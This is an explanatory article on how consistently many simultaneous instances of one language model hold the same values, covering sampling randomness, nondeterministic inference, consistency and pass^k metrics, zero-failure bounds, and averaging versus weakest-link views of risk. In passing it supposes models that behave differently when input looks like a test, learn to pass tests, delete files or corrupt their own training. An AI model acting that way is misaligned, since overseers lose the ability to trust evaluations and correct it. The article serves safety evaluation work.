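# Value stability across many simultaneous instances of one AI model

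## One model, many simultaneous instances

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. What it generates depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while the model is in service. Weights are data like any other, so a company can copy them onto as many machines as it can pay for and serve a great many people at once. Each conversation or task has its own instance: a running copy of the model with its own context, which is the text the model takes as input at that moment. (On the hardware, one loaded set of weights usually handles many conversations side by side. The separate context is what makes them separate instances.)

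Researchers also speak of a model's values, meaning here its dispositions to favour some outcomes or acts over others, as inferred from what it says or does. The term makes no claim about inner experience. Evidence about a person's values comes from one choice after another, but thousands of instances of a model can face the same choice in the same minute, and some may act differently from the rest. The stability of a model's values therefore depends on how much they vary across instances as well as how much they change over time.

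### How an answer comes about

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the weights determine a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a fixed function from an input to a probability distribution over outputs. Every instance has the same function, but their random draws differ.

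Temperature, written T, controls how much randomness enters each draw. If z is the score of a token, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low T widens the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability, and a high T narrows them. At T = 0 the software always takes the top token instead of drawing at random, which is called greedy decoding. Some systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, either by keeping a fixed number of candidates (top-k) or by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (top-p). In OpenAI's and Google's APIs, temperature ranges from 0 to 2 and defaults to 1.0. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) reports that most public chat interfaces also use 1.0, so ordinary users get responses whose tokens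 are drawn at random.

The software draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator. A starting number, called the sampling seed, determines the generator's whole sequence, so the same seed and exactly the same probabilities would produce the same tokens again.

### Three samples from one prompt

A sample is one output the model produces through such draws. Suppose a user writes, "The safety report is due tonight and I haven't read it. Should I sign?" To keep the arithmetic simple, this example allows only two tokens at each of the first two steps and uses invented probabilities. The first token is "Wait" (0.90) or "Sign" (0.10). After "Sign", the next token is "nothing" (0.95) or "it" (0.05).

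- Sample A draws "Wait" and continues: "Wait until you have read it."
- Sample B draws "Sign", then "nothing": "Sign nothing you have not read."
- Sample C draws "Sign", then "it": "Sign it tonight and read it tomorrow."

A and B give the same advice even though their first tokens differ. C starts with the same token as B but gives the opposite advice. Once the unlikely token "it" is drawn, every later probability depends on that token. The most likely continuations are then those consistent with advice to sign, so a single draw changes what the model advises.

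The probability of sample C's opening is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one answer in 200. With the same scores, the formula gives about one in 30,000 at T = 0.5, about one in 21 at T = 2, and none at T = 0. A tester who ran this prompt a thousand times at temperature zero would see "Wait" every time, while users at the default setting would be told to sign about five times in a thousand. Joshi and colleagues report the same gap in their experiments. Deterministic runs underestimate risk because rare dangerous completions appear only under repeated sampling. Their paper is a polemic in favour of randomness, but this finding follows from the arithmetic.

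### Why temperature zero does not make instances identical

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. For a technical post titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gave Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

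The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds after each addition. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. This rounding makes the total depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes its token scores through an enormous number of additions, and a different order shifts the scores very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied for first place, a slight shift is enough to swap them.

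The literature disagrees on why the order of addition varies between runs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute this to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the main cause is variation in batch size. Servers process requests from different users together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of addition. Rerunning exactly the same batch would give exactly the same result, but users don't control who else is sending requests. A later experiment supports the company's explanation, at least for a small model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran text sequences twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed the top token at 62 of them, or 0.19%,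 and in all 62 the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other.

Even a rate of 0.19% matters because each token conditions the next. If flips struck independently at that rate, an answer of about 365 tokens would have a 50% chance of containing at least one. Before applying their remedy, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had models write out solutions to school mathematics problems, and 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the solo and batched runs.

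Differences in hardware and batch size can change a model's final answer. Yuan and colleagues tested models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. That accuracy figure is the extreme case. On a larger mathematics set, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. At one point where two runs diverged, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, while in the second "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

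For the study of values, numerical differences are the least worrying source of disagreement between instances. They matter only when two options are almost equally likely, and ordinary sampling at temperature 1 would already split instances roughly evenly in those cases. However, they do mean that a fixed sampling seed doesn't guarantee an investigator the same output twice, since the probabilities from which the software draws may have shifted slightly.

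Engineers can make the outputs identical. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 Feynman answers matched, though a test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. But Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism also makes exploits reliable, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of one instance will get it out of all of them.

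### Different prompts, different histories, different models

Sampling and rounding produce differences between instances that start from the same text. Most instances in service start from different text, because they have different instructions from the businesses that deploy them, different users and different documents. Each of these changes the probabilities themselves. If the user in the example had added "my boss says it's fine", the chance of "Sign it" might be one in 20 or one in 2,000, and sampling from the original prompt would not show which.

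Dalla Pria and colleagues tried to compare the effect of chance with the effect of wording. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times, at temperature 1.0. They then rewrote every question in five styles (one asked for step-by-step reasoning, another for a comparison of possible explanations) and ran each version 30 times. Another model scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's answers were more similar across rewordings than across repeats of one wording.

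The score for repeats came from comparing individual answers, while the score for rewordings came from comparing averages over 30 answers, which smooths out most of the random variation before the comparison. The scores therefore do not show that wording matters less than chance. The measure is also coarse for studying value stability, since two long answers about cooked poultry can share nearly all of their content and still differ on whether to eat it.

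Over a long task, instances can diverge in a way that a single question can't show. A model's earlier output is part of its context, so a chance difference at one step changes the prompt at the next. Two agents (instances that carry out a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results) may begin with identical instructions and, after a hundred steps, be working from texts with little in common. If they then disagree, the disagreement can't be clearly attributed to either chance or their different circumstances, because those circumstances arose by chance.

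A fourth source of difference, the training seed, produces different models rather than different instances of one model. The seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples, so changing it changes the final weights. If two models trained from different seeds disagree about the safety report, that is evidence about how reliably the training method instils a value, but it doesn't show that either model is unstable. It is harder to tell from outside whether answers come from the same model because, as Joshi and colleagues note, providers may replace the weights behind a product name without announcing it. Two answers given a month apart under the same name may therefore come from different models.

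### What instances share

All instances of a model share the same weights, so they share whatever training instilled, including any flaws. They normally share nothing else. Using a model doesn't change its weights, and a chat continues only because the software includes the earlier messages in each new prompt. When the conversation ends, no other instance has any trace of it. Requests processed in the same batch can slightly affect one another's rounding, but no content passes between them.

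Instances of a model behave independently unless text written by one becomes part of another's prompt. This can happen when agents on the same project read and edit the same files or send each other messages, or when a memory store saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into the context of later ones. A bad plan in a shared file, for example, can reach every agent that opens the file.

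Someone who misleads a client on Monday remembers it on Tuesday, and that memory affects what they do next, whether they apologize or tell a second lie to protect the first. People are inconsistent too, but a person's lapses belong to one history, in which each can influence what comes after. When one instance of a model misleads a user, the thousands of others running beside it neither learn from the lapse nor pick up a habit from it. The lapse is just as likely on the thousandth sample as on the first, and it will keep occurring at that rate until someone outside the model changes the weights or prompts.

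### The scale of deployment

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion on 29 September. That figure counts people, who may each open many conversations, and more than one model answers them. If every user brought a model one comparable decision a week, and the model acted badly in one case in a million, about 1,200 bad outcomes would result each week.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a figure closer to a count of instances. In August 2026 its main internal platform had roughly 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a news report of 17 September. Automated monitoring screens each action before it takes effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month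 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 decisions. A block doesn't prove bad values, since it may have stopped an honest mistake or been a false alarm. It is also unclear from the rate whether the blocks were spread evenly over the 30,000 agents or came mostly from a few of them, which would call for quite different responses. Humans look at few individual cases. Mint reports that a separate system that reviews past activity passes them about 50 a week.

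Joshi and colleagues distinguish between outputs that are identical bit for bit, outputs whose frequencies stay the same across sets of runs, and outputs that differ in wording but not in meaning. A model could meet the second standard and still consistently advise one user in 200 to sign a safety report without reading it. Anyone who calls a model's values stable has to specify what should stay constant, across which prompts, and how many samples are needed to test it.

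A model's average behaviour is what a typical user encounters. The tail consists of rare outputs and of rare prompts on which bad behaviour is unusually likely, and at this scale some users will encounter it. One can improve while the other gets worse, and a judgment about the model's values then depends on which deserves more weight.

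## How value stability across instances is defined and measured

Most of the replies a model could give to the user with the unread safety report differ only in wording. To study the model's values, a researcher groups the possible replies by the advice they give and adds up the probabilities in each group. If x is the prompt, y a reply and a an answer or act, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c(a)} P(y \mid x)$$

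where c(a) is the set of replies that amount to a. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, call this the action likelihood. In the invented example, the likelihood of advice to sign is 0.005.

Scherrer and colleagues estimate the action likelihood from a sample of replies, because nobody can list every possible one. They sort the replies into groups with a matching rule and count how many fall in each group. The rule also needs checking, because counting a reply like "I'd sign nothing tonight" as advice to sign will make the model look less stable than it is.

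On this definition, a model's value on a question is the whole distribution of answers or actions it produces in response to a prompt. The centre of the distribution is the most common answer or, on a numerical scale, the average. The spread is how much the samples differ, and the tail is the rare answers far from the centre. Suppose one model rates the wrongness of a lie as 6 out of 10 every time, while another rates it 2 half the time and 10 the other half. Both models average 6, although the second never gives that rating.

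Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, also object to describing a model by a single average. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and represented each model's answers as a cloud, with a centre and a dispersion, in a space of ten basic values such as power and tradition. Because the queries covered 625 scenarios, a cloud could be wide because the model answers erratically or because it responds differently to different scenarios. Researchers would need repeated samples from the same prompt to tell which.

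### Two models with the same average rate

Two hypothetical models share one kind of bad behaviour, such as advising people to sign safety documents they haven't read. Model A misbehaves in 1% of samples on every prompt. Model B misbehaves every time on one prompt in 100 and never on the other 99. Both average 1%, so a user with a randomly chosen prompt runs the same risk with either.

Three common measures describe how far samples from one prompt agree. Here p is the probability of each possible answer.

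| Measure | Formula | Model A, any prompt | Model B, any prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the commonest answer | largest p | 0.99 | 1 |
| Chance that two samples agree | sum of p² | 0.98 | 1 |
| Entropy, in bits | −(sum of p log₂ p) | 0.08 | 0 |

Entropy measures unpredictability. It is 0 when every sample gives the same answer and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. B gets a perfect score on every row, including on the prompts where it always misbehaves.

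When there are more than two possible answers, one measure can stay the same while the others change. If 60% of samples give one answer, the share of the most common answer is 0.6 no matter how the other 40% are split. If the other 40% all give the same answer, two samples agree 52% of the time and entropy is 0.97 bits. If they split evenly among four answers, agreement falls to 40% and entropy rises to 1.77 bits.

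*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's consistency on pass-or-fail tasks as (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on a task. This is the chance that two runs agree, rescaled so that a 50% success rate scores 0 and the same result on every run scores 1.

Plugging observed shares into these formulas overstates consistency when there are few samples. In five tosses of a fair coin, the side that comes up more often accounts for 69% of the tosses on average. Rabanser and colleagues' score, calculated from five tosses, would average 0.2 for that coin, though the true score is 0. Counting agreement only between pairs of distinct samples removes the bias.

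Long answers rarely match exactly, so Dalla Pria and colleagues took 30 answers, scored how similar each pair was in meaning, and averaged the 435 scores.

Sometimes the interest lies in how a model ranks several values against one another. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had models argue about everyday dilemmas with the most important considerations first, and inferred a ranking of values from how early each one appeared. They drew 10 responses at temperature 0.9 and averaged the Spearman rank correlation over every pair. For m values without ties, this correlation is

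$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a value's ranks in the two responses. Identical orderings score 1 and reversed orderings −1. If one response ranks honesty, kindness, autonomy and loyalty in that order and another swaps honesty and kindness, the correlation is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if the swap is between autonomy and loyalty, although a change at the top of the ranking is more likely to change what the model advises.

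### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A business needs its customer-service agent to follow the rules every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Pass^k is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. If the chance of success on a task is s, the chance that all k attempts succeed is sᵏ. In the study of values, a success is a sample without the bad behaviour.

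Suppose a tester picks one prompt at random and runs it 100 times. With model A, each sample has a 1% chance of showing the behaviour, so the chance that none of the 100 do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With model B that chance is 99%, because 99 prompts in 100 never produce the behaviour. The tester will usually detect the behaviour in A but will nearly always conclude that B is safe.

The same arithmetic helps interpret Yao and colleagues' results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. Its success rate must therefore have varied widely between tasks, and it must have completed some of them almost every time.

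An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. At k = 100, model A has a pass@k of nearly 100% and a pass^k of 37%, while model B scores 99% on both. The gap between A's scores shows that its behavior is random, but the lack of a gap for B is not evidence that B is safe.

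To estimate pass^k from n samples of which c were clean, Yao and colleagues count what fraction of all possible sets of k samples contain no failure:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 18 clean samples out of 20 and k = 5, this gives 0.55. Simply raising the observed share of clean samples to the fifth power gives 0.59. Milletarì and Kundu show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) that this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average, because it in effect counts some samples more than once as if they were new attempts.

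### Variation within and between prompts

The law of total variance gives the difference between A and B an exact form. Let Y be 1 if a sample shows the bad behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and let r(x) be the per-prompt rate, the probability that Y is 1 on prompt x. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[r(x)(1-r(x))]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(r(x))}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

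where E is the average over prompts. For model A, r is 0.01 everywhere, so the within-prompt part is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the between-prompt part is 0. For model B, r is always either 0 or 1, which makes r(1 − r) zero on every prompt. The rates themselves have a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, all of it between prompts.

A and B have the same total variance because they have the same average rate, and for a yes-or-no behaviour the total depends only on that rate. Only the split between the two parts of the variance adds information. Many models would fall somewhere between A and B. For example, a model that misbehaves half the time on one prompt in 50, and never otherwise, also has an average rate of 1%, but its variance is divided almost equally between the two parts. Research on error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples, applies a similar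 split to mistakes.

Estimating the split takes at least two samples per prompt. If a tester runs 10,000 prompts once each, both models will fail about 100 times, and the tester can't tell them apart from the results. If the tester runs every prompt twice, A will fail exactly once on about 198 prompts and twice on about one. B will fail twice on about 100 prompts and never just once.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance within a prompt "prediction variance" and the variance between prompts "data variance". He points out that researchers usually can't measure prediction variance directly in people, because people never completely forget their earlier thoughts. With a model, researchers can draw many independent answers to the same prompt.

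A third level is often useful because one question can be worded in many ways. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides variance into differences between questions, between rewordings of a question, and between runs of the same text. But its experiments used only one run per rewording, so they can't separate variation between runs from the effect of wording. A model that answers at random would therefore look sensitive to wording.

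The split also determines how much a test reveals about the average rate. With M randomly chosen prompts and N samples of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the estimated average as

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{M} + \frac{E[r(1-r)]}{MN}$$

Extra repeats shrink only the within-prompt term. With 100 prompts and 100 samples of each, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points for model A and 1 percentage point for model B. For B, that is as large as the rate the tester is trying to measure, and the 10,000 samples give no more precision than 100 would. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, when the correct figure was 0.073.

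### What zero failures can exclude

A test that finds no bad behaviour still leaves room for some. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent samples are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds once n is fairly large.

| Clean samples | 95% upper bound on the rate |
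| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten clean samples are not enough to rule out a model that misbehaves one time in four. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 clean samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for tests that try to provoke harmful output. The 95% confidence means that a model with any higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower, because that probability would also depend on what one believed before the test.

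*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval. It allows 2.5% for error at each end, which raises the upper bound for ten clean samples to 31%. When no sample is harmful, the lower bound is always zero, so a clean test can't distinguish a behaviour that never happens from one that is rare. The ordinary standard error is misleading here because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, it is exactly zero when every run succeeds, which wrongly implies that the tester has established a failure rate of zero.

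A clean result also does little to distinguish one low harm rate from another. In Kaur's example, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding no harm if the true rate is 0.1%, and a 77% chance if it is 0.05%. For rates like one in a million, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that about ten samples per prompt will normally find nothing. It proposes predicting, for each prompt, a lower bound on the number of samples needed to get an unsafe one. Extreme-value forecasting can also estimate such rates, by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a test.

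A thousand clean repeats of one prompt put only that prompt's rate below about 0.3%. If the model is B and the prompt is one of its 99 harmless ones, that bound is correct, but users who send the harmful prompt will still get bad advice every time. To bound the average rate, the tester has to choose the thousand prompts at random from those that users send. Even in a test of only 100 runs, drawing a new prompt at random for each run has a 63% chance of exposing B, compared with 1% for repeating a single randomly chosen prompt. Either method has a 63% chance of exposing A.

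The bound also assumes that samples are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that repeated agent runs can share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template or stored data from earlier requests. Suppose an agent deletes files only when a certain web service is down, and the service stays up throughout the test. A thousand runs without a deletion are then closer to one observation than to a thousand. Kaur adds the condition that good behaviour on the test must carry over to material outside it, which no sample size can ensure. It may not carry over if the model has learned to pass the test, or if it behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

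### Same conditions and changed conditions

Dalla Pria and colleagues use two terms to distinguish these issues. Repeatability is agreement among answers to exactly the same prompt. Reproducibility is agreement when something about the conditions changes, such as the wording of the prompt. Model B is perfectly repeatable, but it isn't reproducible if its one harmful prompt is a rewording of a harmless one, because a user who rephrases the question gets the opposite advice.

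Scherrer and colleagues measure how much a model's answers vary within one form of a question and across different forms. They put each moral dilemma to a model in six forms, made from three templates and two orders of the options. The entropy of the pooled answers equals the average entropy within each form plus a term for disagreement between forms. For example, a model that always picks one action under three forms and the other action under the remaining three has pooled answers split 50–50. That is an entropy of 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between forms. A model that picks at random under every form has the same pooled entropy, but none of it comes from differences between forms. Pooled entropy alone therefore can't distinguish an undecided model from one that is decisive within each form but extremely sensitive to phrasing. Scherrer and colleagues consider that combination of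 decisiveness and sensitivity hard to interpret as a belief.

Rabanser and colleagues test reproducibility by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can miss the failure that matters for values. If rewording moves model B's bad behaviour from one prompt in the set to another, its accuracy is 99% before and after, so it scores 1 even though two users would get the opposite advice. Comparing answers prompt by prompt would reveal the change.

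### Which prompts count as the same situation

Reproducibility makes sense only for prompts that should get the same answer, so researchers have to decide which prompts those are. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that all variants of a prompt measure the same thing, so it holds the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method constant and varies little besides the wording.

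Nair and Wang deliberately vary the format, comparing the values a model expresses in short answers with those in long ones, because real users want answers of different lengths and the model's values should stay the same across them. They treat a difference between formats as a finding about the model, whereas the stricter view treats it as measurement error. Which view is right depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about what a model does on a particular survey, the format should stay fixed. But a developer who claims that a model is honest presumably means in essays as well as in one-word replies, so Nair and Wang's comparison is relevant to that claim.

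In harder cases, whether a changed answer counts as instability depends on how researchers describe the value, which statistics can't settle. For example, a model might change its answer when the user adds "my boss says it's fine" to the question about the safety report. If the value is never advising anyone to sign a safety document unread, the boss's opinion is irrelevant and the change is instability. But the same change shows good judgment if the value is respect for an employer's decisions, because the added sentence is then relevant. Researchers should therefore choose the description before they see the outputs. Otherwise they can explain away almost any inconsistency by finding some difference between the prompts.

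Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each prompt. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their six forms equally, but acknowledge that a natural weighting would require a model of how people really ask questions. Model A's rate is 1% whatever people ask, but Model B's average is 1% only if its harmful prompt makes up 1% of the traffic. If a news story leads half of all users to ask that question, Model B's average rises to 50% even though its parameters haven't changed.

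### Consistency and good values

None of the agreement measures shows whether the answers are good. A model that always tells people to sign unread safety reports has zero entropy, perfect pairwise agreement and, if the tester has wrongly marked that advice as correct, a perfect pass^k. Zhang and colleagues compare how often a model repeats its most common answer with how often it is right. On a task of predicting which emoji went with a social media post, the first rate exceeded the second by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.39 for GPT-4o, both older models, so they often repeated the same wrong answer. Unlike that task, most questions about values have no answer key, so judging the answers requires a separate moral standard.

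A developer can easily raise consistency without improving anything. If the advice depends on a single token, and the harmful option has a probability of 51% on one prompt and 49% on another, setting the temperature to zero changes those rates to 100% and 0%. Every agreement score becomes perfect, apart from the rare flips that rounding causes. This converts variation within prompts into variation between them, which makes the model more like B.

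Some inconsistency may be appropriate. Scherrer and colleagues deliberately included dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. A model that always gave the same verdict on these would show more confidence than is justified. Random verdicts are also a problem, because two people in the same position could get opposite advice. A model could instead consistently set out the considerations on both sides without choosing one.

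The measures also count every failure equally, whether the unread document is about a faulty kettle or a reactor. Rabanser and colleagues score severity separately and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

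## When one divergent instance matters more than the average

Rabanser and colleagues do combine severity with frequency, in a safety score that they report on its own:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A violation is a breach of any rule on a fixed list, such as a ban on destructive operations, and is weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. An agent that commits a minor breach (0.25) in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a grave breach (1) in 1% of its tasks.

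Whether those two agents are equally safe depends on what a grave breach can do. People who hold the averaging view judge a model by its total expected harm, so a few divergent instances (instances that act against the values the model shows in most others) matter only for the harm they add. People who hold the weakest-link view judge a model by its worst instance, because a single instance may cause an irreversible disaster.

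### The case for averaging

Suppose a million instances each give one customer financial advice, one answer in 10,000 is bad, and each bad answer costs the customer $500. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × $500 = $50,000. This figure is the same whether the bad answers occur independently or in batches, because expected values add either way. Halving the rate of bad answers halves the expected loss, and no single instance deserves special attention.

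Averages also reveal harm that a search for divergent instances would miss. If every instance had the same slight slant, none would stand out. In *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic notes that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

A few of the people a model replaces would also do serious harm. Suppose one human adviser in 500,000 would empty a client's account, compared with one model instance in a million. Replacing a million advisers would cut the expected number of thefts from two to one. If the thefts are independent, it would also cut the chance of at least one from 86% to 63%. Rejecting the model because a theft was more likely than not would therefore mean keeping the worse option. The comparison is less reassuring for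 failures with a shared cause, because the instances are all copies of one model, unlike human advisers.

A zero-failure standard is also unachievable. At temperature 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, the sampling formula gives every token some probability, so no text is impossible. Even very cautious industries accept low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an engineering standard whose strictest level requires a dangerous-failure probability below 10⁻⁵. But a low hourly rate can still be worrying when there are many instances. A million instances running day and night would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks, so at the FAA's target rate they would average one catastrophic error in that time.

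Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when average behavior is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so the system only needs to behave well on average over periods much longer than it takes to retrain it on new data. The model may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens. The condition does not hold for systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

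Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can train on the results. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than the order of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

compared with an aligned model. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the permitted loss per decision shrinks over time. The bound is only useful if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

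Running many instances at once makes k larger. If retraining takes a week, a hundred times as many instances will make a hundred times as many decisions on the old weights. Both k and T then rise a hundredfold over any period, so the bound on total loss rises a thousandfold and the bound per decision rises tenfold. A deployment can therefore stop being low-stakes without any change in the model or in how much loss one decision can cause.

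### The case for the weakest link

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a powerful AI assistant that suggests actions for engineering projects. It defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and gives the example of suggesting an action that creates a doomsday device. Even a million sound bridge designs would not make up for one such suggestion.

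Training usually aims at good average performance, which may do little to control rare harmful behaviour because an event that happens once in a million outputs barely affects the average. Testers can look for prompts that trigger this behaviour and train the model until those prompts no longer trigger it. But users may try prompts the testers never considered, or search harder than the testers did. An attacker who finds one dangerous prompt can send it repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection.

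An instance with good values can still cause a disaster. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One of them, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate how, when any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

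In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if the action's true value is positive, but sees that value plus a random error. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one agent goes ahead is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1. A single agent then mistakenly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. A given agent would misjudge an action worth −5 only about once in 3.5 million tries, but with a million agents, that action has a 25% chance of going ahead.

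Even when all the agents want the common good and make unbiased errors in estimating an action's value, the highest estimate tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, while the average gets closer. An accurate average is therefore not evidence that no agent will act.

The calculation assumes independent errors, but the errors of a model's instances are only partly independent. If a flaw in the weights makes every instance overrate an action by the same amount, a million instances are no more likely to make that mistake than one is. Only the part of the error that differs between instances, because of random sampling and different contexts, becomes more dangerous as their number grows. If a million instances have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the most optimistic estimate will typically be about 4.8 points too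 high. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it will be about half a point too high. Greater consistency between instances therefore protects against a lone reckless one, provided their shared judgment is sound.

Agents can counter the unilateralist's curse without communicating. Each one can ask what the action would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, which means setting a stricter threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. To set this threshold, an agent needs to know roughly how many others face the same choice, which an instance usually can't learn from its context. A developer could set a stricter threshold for all instances, for example by requiring human approval before any irreversible step.

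Such caution has drawbacks, because an instance that reports a fraud when all the others keep quiet is a unilateralist too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues, notes that they concede the historical record does not support their preference for conformity.

### Three ways harm can depend on numbers

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways individual contributions can produce a public good. Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions simply add up. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this rule as X = min xᵢ in a short correction. Under his best-shot rule, the community gets the largest contribution, because there is one overwhelmingly important prize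 that any individual might secure.

His main results concern how much people contribute voluntarily, which has no obvious counterpart among copies of a model. But the rules still apply to copies if xᵢ stands for how safely instance i behaves.

- Harm is additive when each divergent instance does its own damage, as with bad financial advice. Safety then depends on the sum.
- Some harm needs only one instance. If any of a million agents can publish the design of a weapon, safety depends on the minimum.
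- Other harm needs many instances together. In the extreme case where every instance has to take part, one that refuses is enough to prevent it, so safety depends on the maximum.

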